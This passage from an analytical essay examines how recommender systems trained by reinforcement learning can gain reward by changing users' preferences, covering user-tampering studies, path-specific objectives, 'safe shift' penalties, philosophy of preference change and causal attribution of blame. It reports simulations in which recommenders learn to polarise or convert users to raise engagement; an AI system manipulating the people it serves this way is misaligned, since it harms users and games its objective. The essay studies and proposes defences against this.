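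They begin with two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice likes politics, whereas Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is likelier to open an article on federal politics. A causal diagram of the feed therefore needs a variable for the interests that the records miss. Once it has one, a recommendation can lead to reward in two ways:

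- recommendation → click → reward
- recommendation → user's interests → later clicks → reward

Designers intend the direct route. If there is also a route through the user's interests, a system may be able to raise its reward by changing them. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) point out in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* that different algorithms and training paradigms can lead to different diagrams. For example, if training counts only the immediate click, the objective excludes the route through the woman's interests, although those interests may still change.

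Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering learnable when the system can increase its reward by influencing the user's interests. They say a system exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have led it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on interests. This but-for test has an explicit baseline, which many accusations against algorithms lack. Nobody can run it on a live platform, because recommendations can affect every user.

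The definition may also be too broad. Suppose exposure has made viewers similar to the woman keener on diet videos, and the system correctly learns that people with her history now prefer them. Its recommendations could differ from those in the imaginary world only because it is adjusting to her new preferences.

In their simulation, a recommender chooses 30 times among left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and 10 per cent for each of the others. Showing users articles from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on their own side's, up to a limit of 75 per cent. The researchers based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

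With Q-learning, the recommender consistently began by showing left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles to identify their preferences, for roughly the first quarter of the interaction. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and spent the second half showing them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists, whom it could not polarise, what they already liked. The same pattern appeared with users the system had not trained on.

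A standard algorithm can evidently discover such a strategy when the opportunity exists. The simulation can't establish how often real feeds offer that opportunity, since it had five users and one invented rule of persuasion. A crude policy that chose at random for the first third and then stuck with the best-performing source earned similar rewards. This bears on blame because, in this simulation, a company could have had nearly the same engagement without the polarisation. Training still settled on the polarising policy in every repeat.

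### What companies have disclosed

Companies now train recommenders for longer horizons. In *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese video company Kuaishou applied reinforcement learning to the whole history between a viewer and a creator, rewarding the system when the viewer clicks, watches, follows or sends gifts. Their stated aim is to "progressively strengthen the mutual stickiness" of the pair. If a viewer's attachment to a creator counts as a preference, training rewards this system for strengthening it.

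Other systems use a shorter horizon. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning policy optimised for value within a single session. In a test on 40 million users of a video platform, it led to 15.81 per cent more watches of at least ten seconds than a policy optimised only one step ahead.

Pinterest has tried to retain users without relying on reinforcement learning. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues looked for behaviour that predicts when a barely active user will become a regular one (*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, 2026). Saving images and exploring long chains of related images were among the best predictors, so the team trained the company's ranking models on these signals. An earlier Pinterest system (*Save, Revisit, Retain*, 2025) also favours items that a user will probably save and come back to.

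In the 2026 system, engineers tune the weight of each prediction outside the ranking model and test new versions on users for several weeks. The ranking model learns from what people do soon after a recommendation, while the engineers keep the versions that bring people back over weeks. This works somewhat like an outer loop, but population-based training copies whole models, so it has far more room to find a strategy than a search over a few weights.

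One of Pinterest's rewards directly concerns users' interests. Wang and colleagues doubled the training weight of items that a user engaged with and that differed from her established interests. The proportion of weekly users who used Pinterest in two or more ways rose by 0.18 per cent. This reward broadens what people look at, roughly the opposite of what happened to the woman. Pinterest still rewards its model for getting people to take up new things, partly because the company expects them to return more often.

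These disclosures don't show whether any of the systems gains by changing what its users want, since watch time, saves and return visits could rise with or without such a change. A company could help settle this by measuring users' preferences separately from their clicks, under both long-horizon and short-horizon training, and publishing the difference. Krueger and colleagues note that the same problem can arise wherever training uses human feedback, which would include chat assistants.

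### Influence without an incentive

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose keeping long-horizon training without rewarding a system for changing its users' interests. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to manipulate for gain, such as a person's political beliefs. A path-specific objective credits a system only for reward that its actions produce through paths that avoid the delicate part.

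Training scores a recommendation using the interests the user would have had under some default, such as a random feed, rather than her actual later interests. A simpler version uses her current interests. Training would then not reward the diet app for making the woman keener, because it would count the clicks she would have made if the app had not done so.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate this with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent could push that person into the river. Ordinary training produces an agent that pushes the person. If training instead scores every action as though the person were still on the path, the agent takes the long path. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short one. It can still respond to a change that has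 happened, but it has no incentive to cause it.

Farquhar and colleagues also reran the simulated news recommender. Three versions of their objective slowed the drift in users' interests without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows them the same topics more often, so it changes their interests faster, whether or not it has an incentive to. Context swapping looked effective early on because it slowed learning, but it eventually led to more drift.

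Removing a system's incentive to change people is different from giving it an incentive to keep them the same. Krueger and colleagues often prefer removing the incentive, because people also change their minds for good reasons, and a system with an incentive to preserve their preferences might interfere with that.

The method makes a system safe only if the system's unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. A feed may not meet this condition, because if the videos that best match the woman's interest in March also deepen it, a recommender that only matches her interest will deepen it. The recommender in Lankireddy and colleagues' model did this under the aggressive setting, although it treated her taste as fixed.

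A company therefore can't prove that its system didn't cause a harm by showing that training gave the system no incentive to change anyone. The incentive matters more for blame than for causation. A company that trains for long-run retention, knowing that changing people is one way to get it, is easier to blame than one whose feed changed people as a side effect, unless the second company knew about the side effect and did nothing about it.

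Path-specific objectives are also hard to apply. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't establish what the woman's interests would have been under the default feed, so engineers need a simulation of how her interests develop. They could avoid this by treating her interests as fixed, but Kasirzadeh and Evans observe that if a user takes up politics of her own accord, a system that relies on her old interests will keep showing her very little about it. They credit Carroll and colleagues with some progress in modelling how preferences change naturally.

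Somebody must also decide which parts of a person are delicate. In the rerun of the news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' interests but let the recommender build users' loyalty to the platform, assuming that winning loyalty through good service is fine. Someone who has tried and failed to stop using an app might consider loyalty delicate too.

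## When is a change in someone's preferences a harm?

Deciding which parts of a person are delicate requires some view of which changes are bad. In January, the woman in the invented case would probably have been dismayed by the feed she has in April, but in June she tells a friend that she likes diet videos. The logs and the causal history are the same whichever view is right. If her January view is right, the app did something to her that calls for an explanation and perhaps for blame, but if her June view is right, the app introduced her to an interest, as a magazine might have, and so far there is no harm to attribute to anybody.

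Asking her doesn't settle the matter, because the app helped form the opinion she would give. The fact that her new interest came from outside her doesn't settle it either. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) observes that people choose books, restaurants and careers on the advice of others, and argues that this advice helps make them who they are.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a man called Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it later stops, he goes back to his old views. Bob rates each showing at -100 before he is converted and +100 afterwards. The original Bob would want the system never to show him the theories, even if he came to enjoy them.

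If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories three times in a row, the original Bob would score all three showings at -300 in total, and the converted Bob would score them at +300. If each showing gets the score Bob gives it at the time, the first counts as -100 and the other two as +100 each, for a total of +100. Every further showing adds another 100. A system that maximises the sum of these scores will therefore convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning maximise roughly this sum, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

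They describe such cases with a "dynamic reward Markov decision process". An ordinary Markov decision process is a standard model of a decision-maker whose actions move the world from one state to another and earn rewards under a fixed rule. The dynamic version has five parts:

- $S$, the possible states of the world
- $\Theta$, the person's possible cognitive states, which include beliefs and moods as well as preferences
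- $A$, the actions open to the system
- $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$, the probability that an action leads to a given new state of the world and of the person
- $R_\theta(s, a, s')$, the score that the person would give to a step if she were in cognitive state $\theta$

One step can now have several scores, depending on which version of the person scores it. A policy is optimal with respect to a cognitive state $\theta$ if it has the highest expected total score when the person in state $\theta$ scores every step. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach. Bob's situation is ambiguous because his original self wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, while his converted self wants it to always show them.

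The argument that the system ought to convert Bob because +100 is a gain assumes that scores from different versions of him are on the same scale, and that his good over time is their sum. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Each version of Bob could also vote tactically. If the original Bob knew that his later self would outvote him, he could lower his score to -1,000, the converted Bob could answer with +1,000, and neither would have a reason to stop.

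### Which self should judge?

Letting the initial self judge everything gives a system no credit for making a person easier to please, but it risks the lock-in that Tomašev and colleagues warn about. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the company learns his preferences, the system will keep him one, and will convert him again if he drifts away. A therapy chatbot that learned what a patient wanted on his first day might similarly keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that he would have come to question.

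Judging by the initial self can even reward a system for changing someone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this initial ambition pushes him into writing. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the assistant keeps him writing because his initial self would have approved.

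The final self is a worse judge, because the system can choose who that will be. Even when the system plans only one step, converting Bob is the best policy, because the converted Bob scores the result. In another example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. If the assistant is trained for her eventual satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health is easier than continuing to encourage her, and she ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it.

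Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that differ in who judges. The table gives their results for Bob, starting with his original views, and for Derek.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What happens to Bob | What happens to Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The self at each moment | Converted | Left alone |
| Final | The self at the end | Converted | Pushed to write until the last step |
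| Initial | The self at the start | Left alone | Pushed to write |
| Natural shifts | The selves he would have had without the system | Left alone | Pushed to write |
| Constrained real-time | The self at each moment, but the system may not alter how he develops | Left alone | Left alone |
| Myopic | The present self, looking one step ahead | Left alone | Pushed to write |
| Privileged | One self that the designers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Depends on their choice |
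| ParetoUD | Every self he could become | Left alone | Left alone |

Apart from the privileged objective, whose result depends on the designers' choice, only two of the eight leave both men alone, and both are very cautious. Under the constrained objective, doing nothing was the only optimal policy in most of the examples. Carroll and colleagues devised the other, ParetoUD, which lets a system act only if every self the person could become would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. This often rules out any action, and a tutor or therapy chatbot that may not change anybody has little point. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too risk-averse to be practical. They built their tiny examples to expose failures, so the examples show that each objective can go wrong, but not how often it would.

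Diana's case has exactly the same mathematical structure as Bob's. She is tired and scrolling on the couch, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her. Once she has exercised, she is glad she did and wants the trainer to nudge her in future even when she is tired. Many people who would object to converting Bob would let the trainer nudge Diana, although some would find it paternalistic. A formula that uses only the scores must treat the two cases the same way. Any moral difference must come from something the scores leave out, such as the falsehood of the theories or the benefit of exercise.

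### Safe shifts

In an earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) suggest that a company unable to define a good change may still be able to name a few changes it trusts, which they call "safe shifts". If a recommender moves users far from these shifts, the company should look into it, preferably before releasing the recommender.

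The company must predict how a new recommender would affect people, so the researchers train a model of the user on past records of what each user saw and chose. The model estimates a user's current preferences from her history. A fixed formula converts these into a probability of choosing each item on offer, and training adjusts the estimates until the predicted choices match the real ones. To try out a new recommender, the researchers let it select items for the modelled user, draw a choice at random from the predicted probabilities, add the result to her history and repeat. The researchers have to assume the formula because the records never contain preferences. In their tests, a somewhat wrong formula did little damage.

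They propose two safe shifts. One is no change, which they admit is crude, since people's tastes change anyway. The other is "natural" change, which is how a user would develop if she were omniscient, able to take in everything on the platform, and in full control of her own development. No such user exists, so they use a person shown a random feed instead, which at least doesn't steer her in any particular direction.

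The gap between a recommender and a safe shift is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right],$$

where $x_t$ is the item she picks at step $t$, $u_t$ is her preferences under the recommender, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is the preferences she would have had under the safe shift. If the woman's April self would score a diet video at 0.9 and her January self would have scored it at 0.2, that video adds 0.7 to the gap. A football match that both would score at 0.6 adds nothing. The measure therefore ignores changes in her taste as long as what she watches would also have pleased her earlier self.

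Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can check an estimate of a real person's preferences against the truth. The simulated users begin with similar preferences and gradually adopt ones that they expect the feed to satisfy. Users with certain preferences choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. The researchers designed the simulation this way so that a long-horizon recommender would gain by changing users' preferences.

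They trained recommenders with a short horizon (one step) and a long one, each with and without a penalty. The penalised versions score the items users pick by the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had with a random feed, and maximise the sum of the three scores.

| Scored by | Short horizon | Long horizon | Short horizon, penalised | Long horizon, penalised |
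|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | -0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Random-feed preferences | 2.01 | -1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, long-horizon training produced more engagement than short-horizon training, but what users ended up watching had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. Long-horizon training had pushed most users towards the same tastes, and short-horizon training did this to a lesser degree.

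The penalised long-horizon system has by far the best sum, but this is only weak evidence in its favour because training maximised that sum. It also has the lowest engagement of the four. The paper calls the drop slight, but 5.28 is about 30 per cent below 7.49, which might matter to a company that sells advertising.

A real company would have only the learned user model to go by, so the researchers also trained and scored systems with that model alone. The model correctly ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one. Its estimate of the penalised system's sum was nearly right (15.15 against a true 15.52), but it put the unpenalised system's sum at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. An auditor who relied on the model would have been too lenient with the unpenalised system, which most needed scrutiny.

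### What is natural about a random feed?

A random feed also changes people. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, it moved users towards the opposite end of the range from where the other recommenders moved them. That drift isn't neutral, even if it is called natural. A random feed also depends on what the platform holds. If creators have made thousands of extreme diet videos because earlier feeds rewarded them, a random selection will include many of those videos. Without the app, the woman would have had friends, magazines and television, and what she saw and heard from them wouldn't have been random either.

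Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, support penalising the wrong kind of preference change but reject using distance from a random feed to identify it. Some changes are welcome even though a recommender caused them. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that got him to like them would benefit him, but a penalty based on a random feed would treat the change as harmful. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless systems, since any list of safe shifts is likely to be incomplete. Whatever its merits as a baseline for dividing up causes, distance from a random feed is therefore a reasonable warning sign of harm but a poor definition of it.

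### Adaptation and endorsement

Philosophers worried about satisfied people with suspect preferences long before recommenders existed. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when a person stops wanting something because she can't have it, without having chosen to stop. Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes women in rural India who lacked clean water and enough food and did not complain. If satisfaction were the only measure, they would have had no claim to help. Nussbaum instead judges a life by what the person is able to do and be, including her bodily health, regardless of what she says she wants.

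The woman of June is a little like the fox, because her feed held less and less football while she was losing interest in it. But football stayed within reach, further down the feed. We could test how much of her new taste is adaptation by putting football back near the top and seeing whether she watches it. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) studies Amazon's book recommendations using a related idea, *Barrier-to-Exit*, which measures how hard a recommender makes it for people to change their preferences. Adaptation isn't always bad, though. Someone who gives up football after a knee injury and comes to love chess has probably done well.

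In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew argues that people whose choices will change their values should weigh the values of their past, present and future selves together instead of letting one self decide. On this view, the conspiracy theories are a harm to Bob if nearly all the weight goes to the original Bob, and a benefit if nearly all of it goes to the converted Bob. It is also unclear why the values of a self that a company created for profit should count in judging whether the company did wrong.

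Brown prefers a test of endorsement, taken from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. People have desires, and also second-order desires about which desires to have. Brown imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and really wants to paint. She wants to be a lawyer enough to turn up every day, but she doesn't endorse that want, so in one important sense she isn't being herself. By this test, a recommender does harm when it feeds a desire that the user wishes she didn't have. Brown argues that current recommenders often do this, because they learn from behaviour that reveals little about what users endorse. Brown also argues that recommendations can help people understand themselves by prompting them to question who they are.

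Ashton and Franklin call a preference about one's own preferences a meta-preference. For example, someone may like a film but wish he didn't (a guilty pleasure), or dislike exercise but wish he liked it. They hold that causal analysis alone can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, so a recommender has to learn what users think of their own tastes. It could warn users before showing something likely to change their preferences, as film ratings do, or tell a user that it has classified her as a lover of 1970s musicals and let her correct it.

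Their proposal would probably have helped the woman in March, if she regarded diet videos as a guilty pleasure. By June she may be proud of watching them. She would then endorse her viewing more, although her situation had got worse. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones (a burger restaurant changes what people want for lunch, but not their wish to be healthy). They concede that a recommender could be aimed at changing meta-preferences too, and that nobody knows how easy this would be. Brown accepts that people partly construct their second-order desires. The lawyer might form the wish to paint only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in law.

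### How the change came about

If the system can produce even the user's endorsement of a change, one can instead judge the change by the process that caused it. People also have preferences about how they are changed. Ashton and Franklin observe that most people are happy to change through learning and experience they sought out, but unhappy when somebody else changes them without permission, even if they can see it happening. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that 18 per cent of survey respondents opposed AI that pushes a position and tries to influence users. Many of them said they wanted to make their own decisions, an objection that applies even when the influence turns out well.

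*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a similar distinction for the moral judgements people give when they help train AI. If someone changes their answer because they have thought the matter through, developers should follow the new answer. If they changed it for a worse reason, developers may do better to ignore the change. Developers can't tell which happened from a record of answers alone, because it doesn't show what caused the change. The woman's viewing history has the same gap, since it would look much the same whether she had read about nutrition and made up her mind or had simply absorbed what she was shown next.

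We can find fault with how a system changed Bob's preferences without relying on his judgment from either before or after the change, but this doesn't establish that he is worse off. A fair and open process can also end badly, as when someone reads widely, thinks hard and takes up a dangerous diet.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026) combine several of these tests in *Constructive Alignment*. They would let a system pursue a person's well-being only within five constraints, which they call meta-preferences. The system may not add much to the conflict between her urges, goals and values. She should not end up regretting how things went. The system must limit how much and how fast it changes her preferences. It may not increase the factual errors her preferences rest on. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

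The limit on change works like a budget:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B.$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the person's preferences at time $t$, $\pi$ is the system's policy, $\pi_0$ is a baseline policy, $d$ is a measure of distance and $B$ is the budget. A separate cap on each step prevents the system from using the whole budget at once.

Together, these constraints can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which the scores could not. The converted Bob passes the regret test because he has no regrets, but the system has led him to believe many falsehoods, which the trainer has not done to Diana. The woman's case is harder. A video that claims a dangerous diet is safe would break the rule on factual error, but a hundred videos of very thin people might contain no false statements.

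The budget can also miss large changes because it compares average preferences. If a feed is equally likely to make a user much keener on something or much less keen, the averages may match the baseline and the budget may count no change. A system could then divide people sharply while using very little of the budget.

Kanwal and Tran present this as a sketch and have not tested it. They leave open the size of the budget, the measure of distance and the baseline, which for a teaching system might be a human tutor. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention fails when a person's preferences are already harmful, as in addiction. They borrow the word "meta-preference", but their constraints are rules that designers impose, while Ashton and Franklin use the word for what a user thinks of her own tastes, so a company could satisfy every rule and still change her tastes in a way she would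 have refused.

### Harms that need no verdict on preferences

By autumn the woman is ill. A doctor can establish that without deciding whether her taste was better in January or in June. Researchers can likewise measure what happens to a viewer who sleeps four hours a night, a boy who breaks his arm copying a stunt, or a man who loses his savings to a scam he saw in his feed, without knowing anyone's preferences. These are losses on almost any view of what is good for people.

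Preferences still matter in such cases. Climbers accept the risk of injury and parents of small children give up sleep, and we don't usually think anyone has wronged them. The company might say that the woman chose to diet. To answer, her sister would have to argue about how free that choice was, which brings back the questions about endorsement and process. But those questions now concern who is to blame for the illness, and we can know that a harm occurred without answering them.

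The complaints "the app made her ill" and "the app made her want to be thin" therefore need different evidence. For the first, the change in her preferences may be one step towards the harm, and comparing her health with that of similar people who had a different feed would give direct evidence. The second needs evidence that the app changed her preferences and a standard by which the change was bad. Some complaints are only of the second kind. Bob may live to ninety in good health and enjoy every conspiracy theory he sees, and anyone who says the system harmed him has to explain why the original Bob's opinion should count for more than the changed Bob's.

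## Can the harm be divided between the model and the user?

Once everyone agrees that the woman's illness is a harm, and that both the app and her own reactions contributed to it, people will want to know how much each contributed. The company might accept a 30 per cent share while her family insists on 90. Her taste and the feed shaped each other in a loop, which makes the shares harder to work out, but this is a fairly small obstacle. The main difficulty would remain even if she had been through only one round of the loop.

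### Dating the loop

Taste affects exposure and exposure affects taste, which sounds circular until we add dates. The woman's taste on Monday affects what the app shows her that evening, and Monday evening's videos affect her taste on Tuesday. They can't affect what she wanted on Monday morning. If $p_t$ is her taste in round $t$ and $e_t$ is her exposure to diet videos, the one-user equation from earlier becomes two steps:

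$$e_t = k\,p_t, \qquad p_{t+1} = (1-d)\,p_t + m\,e_t.$$

In a diagram of these steps, every arrow points forward in time. Halpern and Pearl (2005) observe in *Causes and Explanations* that one can always timestamp events this way to build a causal model without cycles.

In their framework, a causal model is a set of variables, with an equation for each variable determined within the model. To represent an intervention, we replace one variable's equation with a fixed value and leave the other equations unchanged. For example, take $k = 0.2$, $m = 0.5$ and $d = 0.05$, with her taste starting at 1. If the app continues as usual, her taste after ten rounds is 1.63. If it stops showing her diet videos after the fifth round, her taste ends at 0.99. The later exposure therefore raised her taste by 0.64. This is an ordinary causal claim, and it holds even though her earlier taste helped produce that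 exposure.

Working out when each variable changed requires detailed records. If the company kept only monthly totals, nobody could tell whether her feed or her taste changed first, because both would have changed many times within each month.

### Two causes and 200 per cent

With no exposure ($k = 0$), her taste would fade to 0.60 over the ten rounds. That is 1.03 lower than 1.63, so the feed accounts for the whole difference. If the feed stayed the same but the viewer were someone whom exposure doesn't affect ($m = 0$), that viewer's taste would also fade to 0.60. The woman's susceptibility therefore accounts for the whole difference as well, and the two shares add up to 200 per cent.

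Both calculations are correct. The feed's strength and her susceptibility enter the equation only as the product $mk$, so the change can't be divided between them, just as a field's area can't be divided between its length and its width. If the effects had instead added up, with the feed contributing 0.6 and something else independently contributing 0.4, removing one at a time would have shown each one's share.

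The same thing happens when we divide the feed's effect by date. Removing either the first five rounds of exposure or the last five leaves her taste at 0.99, a difference of 0.64. The two differences add up to 1.28, but removing all ten rounds makes a difference of only 1.03.

Comparing users with each other doesn't reveal the true shares either. The woman's brother, with an $m$ of 0.2, ends at 0.90 on the same app, so the whole gap between the siblings comes from the difference in their susceptibility. If we compared the woman with herself on a different feed, the whole gap would come from the feed. In a survey of one app's users, most of the variation may therefore appear to come from the users because they all had the same app.

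### Forcing the shares to add up

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, always produces shares that add up to the total. It adds the causes one at a time, credits each with the change that results, and averages those credits over every possible order. In the woman's case, the first cause added changes nothing and the second produces the whole 1.03, regardless of the order, so each gets half, or 0.515.

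Because the rule is symmetric, any two causes that do no harm separately get half each, whatever the app and the viewer are like. The shares also depend on how many causes we list. The app could not have shown the woman extreme diet videos if nobody had made them, so creators are arguably a third necessary cause. Including them cuts the woman's share from a half to a third, although nothing about her has changed. Her family's lawyer could instead list the model, the interface and the retraining schedule separately, which would raise the company's combined share to three-quarters.

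The division also depends on the baseline. A feed with no diet videos is an extreme alternative, and the company might say the fair comparison is a milder feed with $k = 0.1$. The woman's taste would have stayed at 1.00 on that feed, so the effect of the actual feed is 0.63 instead of 1.03. Her family might reply that everyone is affected somewhat by what they watch, and that the fair comparison for her is an ordinary person such as her brother. The table shows the Shapley division for each combination of these baselines.

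| Alternative feed | Alternative viewer | Change to divide | Feed's share | Viewer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diet videos ($k = 0$) | Unaffected by exposure ($m = 0$) | 1.03 | 50% | 50% |
| Milder feed ($k = 0.1$) | Unaffected by exposure ($m = 0$) | 1.03 | 31% | 69% |
| No diet videos ($k = 0$) | Her brother ($m = 0.2$) | 1.03 | 65% | 35% |
| Milder feed ($k = 0.1$) | Her brother ($m = 0.2$) | 0.89 | 45% | 55% |

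The feed's share ranges from 31 to 65 per cent even though the events, the equation and the rule are the same in every row, and each side can defend the baseline that suits it. Even an agreed share would belong to the deployed system rather than to the model alone, because a company might halve $k$ by changing a business rule without changing the trained model.

### When her friends would have done the same

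Taste varies by degree, but an illness either happens or doesn't, and we can ask what caused it without assigning shares. Suppose the woman falls ill if her taste ends above 1.5. She would have stayed well without the diet videos or if they hadn't affected her, so under the but-for test both the videos and her response to them are causes. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives a similar example of a forest so wet that it burns only if lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match.

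Suppose the woman's friends were on the same diet and sent her similar videos every day, and that either their videos or the app's would have been enough to make her ill. Under the but-for test, neither the app nor her friends caused the illness, as with the two hunters.

Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual causation handles such cases by applying the but-for test in altered circumstances, which they call contingencies. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

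1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. Under some permitted contingency, the outcome depends on the event.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. (The cause can't be "the app showed her diet videos and it rained".)

If her friends had sent nothing, whether she fell ill would have depended on the app, so the app is a cause of her illness. By the same reasoning, her friends are too.

The definition has to restrict the permitted contingencies, or it would count too many things as causes. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives a later version of the definition, which permits only contingencies that hold other facts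 as they actually were. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw was a cause.

Suppose the woman's friends were in Billy's position. They sent her links that she never opened because she had already seen the videos in the app. Without the app, she would have opened the links and become ill anyway. But if we hold fixed that she opened none of them and take away the app, she stays well. This makes the app, rather than her friends, a cause of her illness. A company that says her friends' links would have made her ill anyway may be right that its app fails the but-for test, but it hasn't shown that the app was not a cause.

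The versions of the definition disagree if she watched both sets of videos. Under the 2015 version, we can't suppose that her friends' videos were absent, so neither the app nor her friends are a cause separately. The two together are the cause, and each is part of it. All versions agree whenever a single event passes the but-for test. Halpern admits he knows of no convincing argument that any one definition is the right one.

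The answer also depends on which variables the causal model includes. If it records that the friends sent links but not whether she opened them, it can't distinguish the app from the friends, and both count as causes. Only variables that the model is built to explain can be causes, and everything else is background, like the oxygen in the forest. An analyst at the company who treats the feed as background and the woman's choices as variables can find that her choices caused the illness, while an analyst for her family can do the reverse and find that the feed caused it. Halpern notes that disagreements about causes are often disagreements about the model. Halpern and Pearl consider this an advantage, because the argument is then about which model better describes the world.

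### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a scale to this definition. They count the smallest number of other things, $N$, that would have to change before the outcome depended on the event. The event's degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{N+1}.$$

If a candidate wins an election 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6 to 5, every winning vote is decisive, so each voter who cast one has a degree of responsibility of 1.

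When the app and the woman's susceptibility are both necessary for her illness, each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If she also watched enough of her friends' videos to make her ill even without the app, the app's degree falls to 1/2, and a second app with an equally harmful feed would lower it to 1/3. Her susceptibility keeps a degree of 1 in all three cases, assuming none of the videos would have harmed her without it.

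These degrees needn't add up to one, as shares would. In the 6–5 election they add up to six. They are also awkward to use for assigning blame, because the app's degree falls when others do the same harm, even if the app behaves as before. A company could therefore reduce its responsibility by pointing to equally bad competitors.

The case of the unopened links is less certain. If we allow a scenario in which the woman ignores the links even without the app, the app's degree of responsibility is 1. If we rule out that scenario as unrealistic, because she would have opened them, it is 1/2. Chockler and Halpern find the same ambiguity in Suzy's throw.

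People's judgements seem to follow the scale fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which participants judged individuals' responsibility for a group's result in a game of counting triangles. A modified version of Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted these judgements better than a simple counterfactual model or a model based on how far each person's count was from the correct number. The experiment concerned responsibility within groups of people, so its result may not carry over to a person and an app.

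### Assigning causes inside the recommender

Auditors can give a recommender altered data and see what it does, which is much harder to do with a person. *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Akpinar, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses this method to separate three causes of a recommendation: the training data, the user's own history and the algorithm. Auditors can't tell from the recommendations alone which was responsible. An Instagram user's feed may be narrow, for example, just because they watch only dog videos even when the app offers others.

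Their audit has three steps. The auditor decides which changes to the training data or the user's history to allow, takes the next recommendation as the outcome, and measures how it responds. They describe two such measures:

- **Reachability** is the highest probability that the system would recommend a given item if the user changed up to a set number of entries in her history.
- **Stability** measures how far a user's recommendation could move if the data of a few other users changed and hers stayed the same.

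If the woman could have brought football back to the top of her feed by changing ten entries, she had some control over the feed. If no ten changes would have done so, it is harder to hold her responsible for the narrowing. If the result is unstable, the behaviour of a few strangers could also have changed what she saw.

However, the audit covers only one step. An auditor can delete ten diet videos from her April history and see what the app would recommend next, but this doesn't show what she would have watched in May. Akpinar and colleagues leave the effects of a change on later time steps to future work. The app's earlier recommendations also partly shaped the April history.

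*FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies degrees of responsibility to the parts of a recommender. Large systems often collect candidate items by several routes, such as general popularity or the choices of similar users, and then merge and rank them. The researchers built a system with nine routes and tested it on public records of film ratings, beauty product reviews and online purchases. For each user, they switched off every combination of routes and recomputed the recommendations.

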